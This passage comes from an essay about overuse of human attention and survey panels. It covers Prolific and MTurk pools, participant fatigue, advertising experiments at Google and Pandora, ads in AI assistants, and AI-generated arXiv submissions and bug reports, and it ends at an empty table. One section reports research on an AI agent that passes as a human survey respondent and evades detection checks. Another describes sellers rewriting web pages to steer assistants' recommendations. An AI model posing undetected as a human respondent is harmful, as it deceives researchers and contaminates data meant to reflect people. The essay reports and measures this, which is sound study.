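Both counts are now out of date. Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). Prolific has grown quickly. In June 2026, Osbourne reported over 350,000 participants active within the previous 90 days, about 100,000 more than in April. A capture-recapture estimate would probably be smaller, especially if "active" means what it does in Prolific's search filter, which includes people who have only logged in.

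The average workload on Prolific looks light. Sinha says participants worked over 8 million hours in 2025. Stanford Graduate School of Business says Prolific has about 200,000 active members, which would mean roughly 40 hours per person, or less than an hour a week. A minority may still do most of the work, as on MTurk, but Prolific doesn't appear to publish how the hours are distributed.

A panel's answers can also become less useful even when its members stay. Four kinds of loss are easy to confuse: members leave, tire during a session, become too practised to react naively, or let AI write their answers.

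### Leaving and tiring

In these studies, new workers joined MTurk about as fast as others left, so departures alone did not shrink the pool. Blaming overuse for the departures would require evidence that getting more work, or worse work, made people leave sooner. Stewart and colleagues measured how many people left but not why, and no experiment seems to have settled the question.

There is much better evidence for tiredness within a session. In *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, researchers randomised whether questions came early or late in face-to-face surveys lasting two to three hours. An extra hour before a question made people 10% to 64% more likely to skip it and lowered recorded spending on food by 25%. *I Am So Tired! I Don’t Know What to Do!* describes a similar experiment in which people scored 5% to 15% lower on financial literacy when the questions came at the end of a survey.

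Short paid tasks seem to do less damage. *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* reports that careless answering rose slightly but detectably when people from MTurk and another panel made as many as 30 choices in a row. Those tasks resemble the comparisons that AI developers buy, although someone who rates AI answers for a living may do far more than 30 in a day.

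There is little direct evidence on such people. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tracked quality over long sessions of comparing AI answers. Quality fell by 0.08 per hour when people simply chose between two answers, by 0.06 when they used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 when they used the researchers' own method. Each group had only five people, so one unusual annotator could have changed the result.

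A longer project shows how hard it is to identify fatigue. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, in seven batches of 500. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement, the students' agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the last. Two of them also began to give the same label many times in a row, as if labeling without thinking.

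Timing explained more of the decline than fatigue did. Agreement was 98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 65 on those labelled more than a day apart. The later batches took longer, probably because they overlapped with tests and assignment deadlines. But someone who is sick of a job may also put it off, so the timing doesn't rule out fatigue.

Either way, this sort of tiredness is closer to congestion than to depletion, since a night's sleep probably cures most of it. It would become a commons problem if a long task for one customer made people careless on the next customer's task, but none of these experiments followed people from one customer to another.

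### Practised participants

Many psychology experiments work best on people who don't know what the experimenter is looking for, and people who have learned this by taking part before can't easily forget it. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Chandler and colleagues in which effects tended to be smaller when people took part in the same experiment a second time. They also note that cooperation in social games on MTurk has declined, perhaps because players learned from experience, and that practice can inflate measures of ability.

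Studies of smaller effects need more participants, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If practice reduces an effect by a fifth, a laboratory needs 1 ÷ 0.8², or about 1.56, times as many people to detect it as reliably as before. Taking part then gives all of those people practice too.

The supply of naive people recovers only as newcomers arrive. Judging by its own records, a typical laboratory would have expected about 1,900 new workers a quarter. But many of those people also worked for other laboratories, so the seven laboratories together gained only about 3,500 a quarter. If they divided these workers equally and shared none, each would get about 500 a quarter, enough for one study of 1,000 people every six months. This overestimates the supply, since hundreds of other laboratories were also using MTurk.

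Stewart and colleagues call this a "commons dilemma", and it fits the fishery model well. A laboratory that deceives its participants, or uses a classic test, improves its own study but leaves later laboratories with warier participants. It can exclude people who took part in its own earlier studies, but it can't easily stop other laboratories from recruiting them. The workers may lose nothing, though, and may even prefer the extra work.

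AI developers may instead prefer experienced workers. Prolific has a special assessment for AI evaluators, which suggests that customers want skilled raters. Practice presumably improves their skill, unless the work has shifted their tastes away from those of ordinary users. A worker who has taken part in too many psychology studies could therefore still provide good human feedback.

### Answers written by AI

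The newest loss is that survey answers may not come from people at all. Westwood built an AI respondent that gave coherent, plausible answers and evaded the checks meant to catch it (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025). It also imitates mouse movements, hesitations and typos, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

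Whether many such agents work on real panels is a separate question. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish a person who uses AI to help with an answer, an agent that completes a survey after someone gives it a link, and an agent that joins a panel and works there undetected without human involvement. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second, which is much easier than the third because a panel can check identities and compare an account's behaviour across many surveys. One of the researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have a conflict of interest, but the distinction is sound.

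Estimates vary on how often AI answers online surveys. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) gave AI-detection tests to respondents on seven platforms. Failure rates ranged from 6% to 41%, and were about 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on MTurk. People the researchers had verified in person failed 2.4% of the time. If the tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4% of humans, AI would have written about 4% of the answers on Prolific and 39% on MTurk.

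*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports much lower rates among 5,200 respondents on ten platforms, with 11% to 16% on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. Osbourne promotes that study to Prolific's customers, and the company benefits from the low figures. Some of the gap may come from what each detector counts, because a person who pastes in a chatbot's reply might fail one kind of test and pass another. Both sets of results show far higher rates on MTurk than on Prolific.

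People who use AI for help are probably a bigger problem than agents. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* says that reported use approaches one third in writing-heavy online tasks. According to Stanford, the organisational researcher Janet Xu first heard of the practice from a colleague whose respondents had begun to write longer answers with fewer typos and no snark.

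Ordinary fraud may be even more common. The psychologist Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, studied MTurk accounts whose past bad data looked like the work of bots. When these respondents were shown pictures of objects such as an eggplant, 96% gave the Indian English name ("brinjal"). Video interviews confirmed that the accounts belonged to real people, who often had poor English and wanted the money.

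In the commons model, all of this is pollution. Running fewer studies wouldn't bring back good answers, but better screening should. MTurk's decline fits pollution better than exhaustion. Osbourne cites an estimate that a good respondent cost $93.33 on MTurk and $5.68 on Prolific, a comparison that suits Prolific. Amazon gave no specific reason for the closure, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), so nobody outside the company can say how much the bad data contributed to it.

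### Do users get tired of rating chatbots?

Developers also ask their own users for free feedback, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but users mostly ignore them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an AI coding assistant. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. At that rate, the average developer would rate about one answer every four months.

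*Constraining Participation* (2024) seems to contradict this, since 400 of the 526 chatbot users surveyed had used such buttons at least once. Both findings can be true if most people use the buttons occasionally and almost nobody uses them regularly.

But a low rate isn't evidence of fatigue. Nam and colleagues think that people don't want to interrupt their work, which would be true from the first day. A company could test for fatigue by hiding the buttons from a random group of users for a month and checking whether they rated more answers afterwards. No such experiment seems to have been published. Even if an experiment did find fatigue, a company that wears out the users of its own product bears much of the loss itself, as the sole owner of a resource does.

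Companies can also learn from the messages users already write. Nam and colleagues used an AI model to detect approval or frustration in developers' next messages and found one or the other in about 8% of turns, more than thirteen times the rate of button presses. The model's labels matched those of human judges in 75% of the cases they checked. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found such feedback in 454 of 1,000 longer conversations from one public collection and 485 of 1,000 from another.

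This takes no extra effort from users, but it mostly picks up complaints. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of user messages contained positive feedback, because satisfied people often leave without commenting. A developer who treated silence as indifference would badly underestimate how often the model did well.

### A labour market with some costs left out

Pay is the biggest difference between a panel and a fishery. Panel members sell their time and can turn down tasks that pay too little, so the customer already bears much of the cost of using that time. If AI companies bid up wages, psychologists with small grants will struggle to recruit, but this is ordinary competition for labour, in which workers gain and nothing is used up. Higher demand can also draw in new people, which may partly explain Prolific's growth. Sacra's *$350M/year Mercor for human personality*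 says Prolific shifted its focus to AI work in 2023 and estimates the company's annualised revenue at about $350 million in April 2026.

One result from MTurk seems to count against this view. Stewart and colleagues found that better pay did not help laboratories reach more people. They estimated a pool of about 8,400 workers for the worst-paid quarter of tasks and 6,200 for the best-paid quarter. But the laboratories had not set pay at random, and the researchers suspect that the most active workers took the good tasks before anyone else saw them. The result reflects who gets to a task first, and is little evidence of how many people would join if pay rose across a whole platform.

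The wage doesn't reflect a study's effect on other customers. A laboratory pays the same for ten minutes whether or not it makes the participant suspicious of every later experiment. The worker has no reason to charge for this, since someone else bears the loss. So a market in people's time can exist alongside a commons in their naivety without automatically protecting it.

Private arrangements protect it only partly. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting widely for a first study, then inviting to the main study only the people who gave good answers. This is sensible for any one team, but if every team did it, they might all settle on the same reliable people, who would become practised even faster.

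The platform is better placed to look after the pool because it sees everyone's history and can decide who gets which task. It can also shut down, which no single customer can do. News that Amazon was closing MTurk came about five weeks before the end, and Tech Policy Press' *Mechanical Turk is closing* (2026) reports that most of the workers its author encountered heard it from one another.

### Can AI feedback relieve the pool?

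Developers can also replace some of the human raters with a model. They give it written instructions, have it compare two answers and train another model on its choices. This saves a great deal of human labour, but somebody still has to check that the first model's choices match people's preferences.

*PlaylistEval* (2026) tests AI judges that compare answers about very long videos. To check the judges, the researchers showed each pair of answers to three MTurk workers. They paid about $716 in wages for 87 hours of work, an average of $8.23 an hour. The AI judges favoured an answer based on whether it came first or second, and the human results helped show that this bias came from the judges rather than the task.

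A developer that uses AI judges may need fewer human judgements for each model but depend more on those it still collects. Total demand for people doesn't seem to have fallen so far. TechRepublic reports that AI has taken over some of the simple tasks people once did on MTurk, but Sinha says demand for authentic human data has kept increasing. Sinha's employer sells that data, though the company's growth makes the claim believable.

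The larger risk is that AI also writes some of the supposedly human answers. Suppose an AI judge agrees with real people 70% of the time. A developer checks it against a panel's labels, but AI secretly wrote 30% of them, and the judge agrees with 95% of those. The measured agreement is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 95%, or 77.5%. The judge looks better than it is, and the developer has paid human wages for labels that AI wrote. *PlaylistEval* guarded against careless workers by making 10% of the questions trivial and excluding anyone who failed them, but a capable AI system would pass those easily.

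Cheap AI feedback therefore makes unverified human feedback less valuable, because customers who can't tell the two apart have little reason to pay more for human feedback. Human feedback may become more valuable when a panel can vouch for its participants' identity and independence. Prolific already competes on this basis. Since April 2026, it has promised customers who use its detection tools double their money back for any participant flagged as an AI agent.

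## Attention to advertisements and notifications

Panel members are paid for their time, while people who look at advertisements usually get free music, search results or another service from a company that sells their attention to advertisers. An advertisement takes much less time than a survey, often only a second or two, but people see far more of them. Companies can vary the number of advertisements at random across millions of users and track the results for a year or more, so there is better evidence of overuse for advertisements than for surveys or panels.

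Attention itself renews daily, but people might become less ready to notice the next message, click on it, or keep using the service that carries it.

### The case for an attentional commons

In *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025) argue that society should treat attention as a commons. They credit the idea to the writer Matthew Crawford, who proposed an "attentional commons" in 2015. Crawford suggested that people would find it easier to protect attention if they thought of it as a shared resource, like air or water.

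Showing that attention is non-excludable is harder than showing that it is rivalrous. Belgroun and colleagues concede that people can in principle keep senders out, since they can choose to read one book and ignore another. But the researchers argue that some signals get through anyway. Ignoring somebody shouting next to you is almost impossible, and they think notifications work in much the same way. They also argue that anyone who posts on a platform can draw on its users' combined attention, unless the company can ban contributors or show their posts to fewer people.

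Most large platforms can control who reaches their users. They rank posts, remove spam and sell advertising space by auction, and no advertiser can appear on Google's results page without Google's agreement. The comparison to a commons works better for email and telephone calls, where a sender needs only an address or a number.

Belgroun and colleagues also rely on a broader definition of "commons", from Italy's Rodotà Commission, that covers things people need to exercise their fundamental rights and develop freely. Attention could be a commons in that sense even if it never ran down. Many of the harms they list, such as poor sleep and political polarisation, don't depend on depletion either. Those harms might justify the tax on attention capture that Belgroun and colleagues propose, but they aren't evidence that senders are using up a shared stock.

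### How senders crowd each other out

Economists have described the competition for attention more exactly. Anderson and de Palma (2010), in *Shouting to be heard in advertising*, model a person who receives n messages and reads only φ of them, chosen at random. Each message therefore has a chance p = φ/n of being read. A sender who posts k messages gets at least one of them read with probability

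1 − (1 − p)^k

Reading a second message from the same sender has no further effect, so each extra message is worth less than the one before. Suppose a message costs c to send, and the sender earns v if at least one gets through. The sender will post the k-th message only if

v × p × (1 − p)^(k − 1) > c

The left-hand side is v multiplied by the chance that the person reads this message and none of the sender's earlier ones. Senders with more to gain therefore send more. Each sender is too small to noticeably affect n and ignores the crowding it causes, but together they lower p for everyone. Anderson and de Palma compare this to a cocktail party where people have to shout because everyone else is shouting.

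In a simple example, 80 senders compete for someone who reads 100 messages a week. The senders form four groups of 20, with different amounts to gain. If each message costs $1 and the senders expect 200 messages in total, the chance p that a message is read is 0.5, and they send 200 as expected.

| Earned by getting through | Messages sent at $1 each | Expected profit at $1 | Messages sent at $2 each | Expected profit at $2 |
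|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 1 | $0.50 | 1 | $1 |
| $6 | 2 | $2.50 | 1 | $4 |
| $12 | 3 | $7.50 | 1 | $10 |
| $24 | 4 | $18.50 | 1 | $22 |

Doubling the cost makes every sender better off, even if they never get the extra money back. Each now sends one message, the person reads all 80, and no sender has a reason to send a second.

The senders could have done even better by each sending one message at the old price. But a sender who cuts back while the others keep sending several gets read less often. At $2, the noisy outcome can no longer last, because these senders would never send enough messages to create the crowding that made them send so many.

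This remedy depends on the person having enough attention to read one message from each sender. If the person in the example read only 60 messages, at least 20 of the 80 senders would go unread at any price. Anderson and de Palma note that a higher cost might still make everyone better off, but they can't guarantee it.

The paper describes attention as a common property resource, but its model is of congestion. In the model, a person who reads 100 messages this week will read another 100 next week, however many arrive this week. The model explains how senders waste money competing for attention, but it doesn't include a stock of attention that could be depleted.

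Anderson and de Palma suggest that the same reasoning might support spending caps in politics, where campaigns also compete to be noticed among many messages. Campaigns may have even less reason than shops to avoid wearing out people's attention, because a candidate gains little from voters' willingness to open emails after the election. This is a prediction from campaigns' incentives, and testing it would require tracking how voters respond to successive messages from different campaigns.

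### Why smaller platforms carry more advertising

Anderson and Peitz (2020), in *Ad Clutter, Time Use, and Media Diversity*, add platforms to the model. Viewers divide their time among several channels or websites and can take in only φ advertisements altogether. If they see a larger number, A, each advertisement has a chance φ/A of sticking, whichever platform showed it. A platform's profit per viewer is

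(λa/A) × φ × p(a)

where λ is the share of the viewer's time that the platform gets, a is the amount of advertising it carries, and p(a) is what its least eager advertiser would pay to reach that viewer for certain. The first term, λa/A, is the platform's share of all the advertisements the viewer sees.

Suppose a viewer sees 40 advertisements a day, 30 from a large platform and 10 from a small one, and retains 10 of them. If the large platform adds one more, its share rises from 30/40 to 31/41, and the viewer retains 0.06 more of its advertisements on average. If the small platform adds one instead, its share rises from 10/40 to 11/41, and the viewer retains 0.18 more of its advertisements. The small platform gains three times as much from the same extra advertisement because most of the advertisements crowded out are its rival's.

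In the model, a monopolist never shows more advertisements than viewers can take in, because it would gain nothing from an extra one. Viewers would still take in only 10, and the monopolist would have to accept a less eager advertiser to fill the extra slot.

Competition for viewers limits advertising clutter, since people spend less time on a platform with more advertising. In the standard model, where viewers can take in any number of advertisements, a new platform therefore reduces advertising on all platforms. Anderson and Peitz find the opposite when attention is limited. After a new platform enters, each existing platform bears a smaller share of the crowding its own advertisements cause, so they all carry more. Viewers may still benefit from the wider choice, but they can be worse off if the new platform is less attractive than the existing ones.

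The evidence for this is mostly informal. Anderson and Peitz cite Nielsen data from 2009 and 2013 in which US broadcast networks had larger average audiences and less commercial time than cable networks. They acknowledge that the overall relationship between audience size and advertising looks mixed. A small channel might run more commercials simply because it is short of money.

### Google's experiments on readiness to click

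Neither model allows for people learning to ignore advertisements. Google studied this directly in its search results, and *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, explains the method. When a company shows more advertisements, clicks usually rise at once because there is more to click on. This rise can easily hide a slow change in how willing people are to click on any one advertisement.

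The researchers separated the two by showing two randomly chosen groups different ads, usually for about three months, and then showing both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had seen earlier. The researchers also compared the groups under identical conditions beforehand, to check that they started out alike.

This design measures the change only when the treatment ends. To track it during the treatment, the researchers added a second experiment, which gave the altered advertising to a new random set of users each day, for that day only. Each day, the long-term and one-day groups saw the same kind of advertising, but only the long-term group had got used to it. Google identified users by browser cookies, so each user counted in these experiments was strictly a browser, not a person.

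The researchers tracked ten changes to the number of advertisements or the way Google ranked them. In each group, readiness to click moved towards a new level along a curve that was roughly exponential. If L is the eventual change, the change after time t is

L × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where τ sets the speed. One value of τ fitted all ten groups reasonably well, but L was positive in some and negative in others.

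*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) measures an advertisement's quality by its relevance and the quality of the page it leads to. People became less willing to click on later advertisements after seeing or clicking on poor ones ("ads blindness"), and more willing after good ones ("ads sightedness"). A fishery has no equivalent of this second effect, because no way of catching fish leaves more of them than not fishing at all.

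By the tests set out earlier, this looks more like pollution than overfishing, since people are learning what to expect from an advertisement. It still creates a commons problem among advertisers. If one company's advertisement leads to a useless page, the disappointed user is less likely to click on the next company's. The first advertiser has no reason to care about those lost clicks, but Google does, because it sells space to both companies. In 2011, Google changed its auction to put more weight on how satisfied people were after clicking.

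Google also cut advertising in its mobile search results by about 50% over two years, after finding strong long-term effects on smartphone users. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business. They worked for Google and had an interest in saying so, but a company is unlikely to make a cut that large unless it believes its own results.

The quality and quantity of advertisements are hard to separate in search, because a page that already shows the best ones can usually add only weaker ones. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) held quality constant and varied only the minimum gap between advertisements. They tested gaps from 3 to 9, compared with the usual 6, with about a million LinkedIn members in each group.

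Over three months, the group shown the most advertising became less likely to click on each advertisement than people who saw the same amount only occasionally. The group shown the least became more likely to click. So quantity matters even when quality doesn't change, but these learned effects were much smaller than the immediate ones. Most were still growing when the researchers reported their results, so they may end up larger.

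### Twenty-one months of advertising on Pandora

Clicking is only one measure of attention. People who dislike advertising may also stop using the service, and that can take longer. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment on nearly 35 million listeners to Pandora, an American internet radio service. From June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora randomly assigned some of its listeners to one of nine levels of advertising on its mobile apps and kept them at that level throughout. The control group heard about 3.6 advertisements an hour, and the nine groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0.

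By the final month, each additional advertisement per hour had reduced listening on Pandora by about 2.1%. The group with the most advertising listened 2.9% less than the control group, and the group with the least listened 1.8% more. Most of the decline came from people who used Pandora on fewer days or stopped using it, and only about 18% came from shorter listening on the days they did use it.

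The effects took 12 to 15 months to level off. Early in the experiment, a 1% increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.02%, and by the end the reduction was 0.07%. A company that ran the experiment for only a month or two would have measured less than a third of the eventual reduction.

Even the full effect is small. The group with the most advertising heard 38% more advertisements per hour than the control group and listened 2.9% less, so it heard about 34% more advertisements in total. In the fishery's terms, extra effort still brought in a much larger catch. If listening kept falling linearly, the total number of advertisements heard would peak at a rate of about 26 an hour, seven times the normal rate. The decline can't be expected to stay linear that far, but Pandora was clearly not close to the point where raising the rate would reduce the total.

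The total doesn't show whether listeners paid attention to what they heard. They may have kept the music on and learned to ignore the commercials, as Google's users did. Pandora would lose little listening time in that case, but its advertisers would get less for their money.

Groups that heard more advertisements bought more subscriptions to Pandora's ad-free version, which cost $4.99 a month, so Pandora kept some of the listeners its advertising had annoyed. Those who left may not have run out of attention either, since they could have moved to another music service.

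### Fewer notifications on Facebook

Notifications can have opposite effects in the short run and the long run. According to *Analytics at Meta* (2023), which quotes the company's data scientists, Facebook sent one group of users only the few notifications it expected them to find most useful. These users visited less at first, as one would expect, because a notification is partly a reminder to open the app.

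The data scientists suspected that people who were happier with the service would eventually use it more, so they ran the experiment for a year. Usage slowly recovered, and by the end the group receiving fewer notifications was using Facebook more than people who received the normal number. They reported no percentages, so we can't compare the gain with Pandora's effects. Facebook changed which notifications people received as well as how many, so the recovery could have come from less junk rather than lower volume.

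A related change at Instagram suggests that many notifications had little effect. Meta (2022) describes a system that sends notifications to the people whose behaviour they are most likely to change, rather than to people who are likely to click. Someone who opens the app ten times a day may click on nearly every notification but would have come back anyway. Meta says this substantially reduced the number of notifications with no decline in use.

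### How quickly does attention recover?

These experiments suggest that attention to advertising adjusts over months, which is too slow to be congestion but fast enough for a company that notices the damage to repair it.

Pandora's results imply a half-life of roughly three months, assuming that "levelling off" means completing 95% of the change and that the change follows an exponential curve. The remaining gap would then have to halve about 4.3 times in 12 to 15 months. The estimate for survey requests, based on Eggleston's census data, was 3.3 months. The similarity may well be a coincidence, because both calculations assume the shape of the curve and they concern different kinds of behaviour. At this speed, a three-month test would capture only about half of the eventual effect, which fits LinkedIn's finding that most effects were still growing after three months.

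The Pandora group with the least advertising is the closest thing to a measure of regeneration. Its members heard about a quarter fewer advertisements than normal, and their listening rose gradually over about the same period as listening fell in the group with the most advertising. But Pandora kept adding new listeners to every group, and they had nothing to recover from. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, a later experiment on more than seven million Pandora users, also found that listening took over a year to stabilise, although subscriptions took less than six months.

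Google's curves also suggest that the damage is reversible. A single rate described both the groups that became more willing to click and those that became less willing, so people may learn to trust advertisements as quickly as they learn to ignore them. The level they recover towards depends on the quality of the advertising they see from then on, whereas a fishery recovers towards a fixed natural level.

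Some losses last longer. Yan warns in *Push Notifications* that people who receive unwanted notifications may turn them off or uninstall the app, which permanently closes that channel. Sending fewer notifications later won't help, because they won't see the improvement. An average across users can hide this loss if most users recover and a few leave for good.

### One owner compared with many senders

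Google, Facebook and Pandora each control the messages on their own service, so they have a sole owner's reason for restraint, which a spammer lacks. But they also had to find out that they were losing something before they would hold back. Hohnhold and colleagues observe that short tests may suggest that more advertisements bring in more money, which their long-term results contradicted. A manager who judges Pandora's advertising by a one-month test will behave like an owner with a short horizon, even if the company intends to be around for decades. Large companies may also have several teams that each want to send notifications, and someone has to stop those teams from collectively overusing the attention of the company's users.

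An owner limits advertising only as far as is profitable, which might leave users with more of it than they would like. Pandora's subscriptions illustrate why. When a company also sells an ad-free subscription, some of the people its advertisements annoy become paying customers, so it loses less by annoying them. Goli and colleagues report that, in the later Pandora experiment, showing some users more advertisements and others fewer could raise subscription profits without reducing overall advertising profits, possibly leaving users worse off. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) studies how advertising affects users' welfare, using an experiment in which Facebook has withheld advertisements from a random 0.5% of its users for nine years.

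No experiment cited here compares a platform that has one owner with a similar one that is open to every sender. The case for ownership rests on theory and on a few companies that publicised their successes. A company that tested sending fewer notifications and lost users would have had less reason to publish the result.

The experiments also don't show whether different companies draw on the same pool of attention. Google's results suggest that one advertiser's poor quality makes people less responsive to other advertisers on Google, but none of these companies measured whether its own messages make people less responsive elsewhere. When Facebook sends fewer notifications, people may become more willing to open messages from their bank or a news app. If so, Facebook gets only part of the benefit of sending fewer and will still send too many, like a large platform in Anderson and Peitz's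 model. If people judge each app separately, Facebook is close to being the sole owner of its users' attention to Facebook.

### Advertising inside AI assistants

Companies that make AI assistants are now making the same choices with less experience. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) surveyed the main products in May 2026. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot placed labelled advertisements below their answers. Google placed them above and below the AI summaries in its search results and, in some markets, inside the summaries. Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of advertising.

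OpenAI began showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users in February 2026, but showed very few at first. In Digiday's *As OpenAI’s ChatGPT ad delivery improves*, one advertising executive described spending only $2,500 of a $250,000 commitment in four weeks. Ordinary trouble with a new product probably explains some of the shortfall, but OpenAI also keeps advertisements out of sensitive conversations and checks that they are relevant before it considers what advertisers will pay. In October, its engineers described showing no advertisement as "an ordinary, successful outcome", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*.

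This is how a sole owner with a long horizon would behave. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week by October, so the company has a lot to lose if people learn to ignore its advertisements. It also has reasons to show more of them. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* described its revenue targets in May as extremely aggressive, and the volume of advertising had been rising since about mid-April. OpenAI also sells ad-free subscriptions, so, like Pandora, it has an incentive to tolerate some annoyance among free users.

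There is little evidence yet that advertising has driven ChatGPT's users away. Digiday reports that the average time per daily user fell from 25.2 minutes on 2 March to 20.6 on 11 May, or 18.3%, but says the data don't establish a direct link with advertisements. The fall is probably too large for advertisements to be the main cause. One participant in an industry meeting said less than 10% of eligible users were in the advertising pilot. If that was still roughly true in May, and those users were typical, advertisements couldn't have reduced the average by 18% even if everyone who saw them had almost stopped using ChatGPT. OpenAI could settle the question by keeping a random group of users free of advertisements for a year or more.

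Asking people about advertising isn't a good substitute for such an experiment. Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* describes an Ipsos survey of 1,085 American adults, 63% of whom agreed that advertisements would make them trust AI search results less. Pandora's listeners might well have said something similar about music, but a large increase in advertising reduced their listening by only a few per cent.

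The learned blindness to advertisements that Google measured might not develop when advertisements are woven into an assistant's answer. People can learn to ignore advertisements only if they can recognize them, and Qiu and Mei cite experiments in which users often failed to notice paid content in a chatbot's reply. Clicks might therefore not fall for a long time, while any disappointment could make users trust the assistant's answers less in general. None of the major products Qiu and Mei surveyed disclosed selling such placements.

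The owner of an AI assistant has less control over its answers than over its advertising space. Qiu and Mei describe how sellers can rewrite web pages and product descriptions to make assistants more likely to mention or choose their products, without paying the company that runs the assistant or asking its permission. OpenAI can decline to show a shoe company's advertisement, but it can't stop thousands of shoe companies from rewriting the pages that ChatGPT reads. Each company keeps its extra sales and bears almost none of the loss if people stop relying on the recommendations. Trust in an assistant could therefore be depleted like an open-access resource, even if the assistant has a single careful owner.

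## Volunteer reviewers facing AI-written submissions

Volunteers who judge research papers, bug reports and code changes usually have to read a submission to find out whether it was worth reading, whereas people can ignore an advertisement they have no use for in a second. Until recently, writing a submission often took days or weeks, which limited how much work any author could make for reviewers. AI has reduced the effort of writing submissions far more than the effort of judging them.

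*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides by the lead developer of the file-transfer program curl, includes an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 possible flaws. Assuming an engineer spent 30 minutes on each, checking them all would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000. Each finding would cost about $36 to check, compared with about 9 cents to produce. Even at three minutes per finding, checking would cost about forty times as much as producing.

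A company that scans its own code pays for the scan and checks the results itself. When a stranger scans a volunteer project and sends in the results, the stranger pays the 9 cents and the volunteers do the checking. In the fishery's terms, fishing has become far cheaper, while the stock, which here is reviewers' time, has barely grown.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv is the largest server for preprints, which are papers that researchers share before formal peer review. Its volunteer moderators don't check papers in depth, but they reject those that fall below its standards. Monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, adds that the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support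 tickets for staff and moderators.

Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) puts the number of arXiv moderators at 150 to 300. If they shared the work equally, each would have had 135 to 270 papers to check in September. Some of the growth is presumably good research that AI helped people finish sooner. But arXiv says many submissions don't meet its standards, and it reports more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more studies split into several articles.

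On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers per calendar month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time with low-quality papers. As a result, other authors' papers could wait days or weeks. Submissions still rose in October to 42,152, about 4% more than in September and a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

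The cap reduces submissions only from the most prolific people and doesn't limit how many people submit. If 20,000 people send one paper a month, 5,000 send two and 1,000 send five, the total is 35,000. A limit of two a month removes 3,000 papers, all from the last group. If 3,000 new people then send one paper each, the total returns to 35,000. A fishery that limits the catch per boat but not the number of boats has the same problem.

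The rules also count a paper with several authors only against the person who uploads it, as The Insider explains, so five researchers who write everything together can still submit ten papers a month. If 21,076 people each submitted two papers, they would reach October's total.

The October figure doesn't show that the cap had no effect, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. Submissions had grown by about half in the year to September, from the 26,646 that RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* gives for September 2025. The cap could also achieve its stated purpose of dividing moderators' time more fairly, even if the total keeps rising. It counts rejected papers because moderators have to look at those too.

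### Passing the work to peer reviewers

Another way to protect moderators is to have others filter submissions. In late 2025, arXiv stopped taking computer science review articles and position papers directly from authors. The Decoder reports that arXiv would rely more on outside peer review instead. This saves moderators' time partly by using the time of journal and conference referees, who are also mostly volunteers and may be just as busy.

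Computer-science conferences have also tried limits, but counting every author towards a limit can penalise students, a problem arXiv avoids. A machine-learning conference might allow 25 papers per author, and a professor might be on 27, each written with a different student who has submitted nothing else. Whichever two papers the organisers reject, two students lose their only submission, while the professor loses 7% of the total. The organisers could look for papers whose other authors have more submissions, but here there are none. Counting only the person who submits, as arXiv does, would spare the students but let the professor's group submit as much as before.

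### How curl's bug reports changed

Many billions of copies of curl are in use. In September 2025, curl's seven-person security team handled three or four vulnerability reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved more than one person.

| Date | Reports arriving | What curl did |
|---|---|---|
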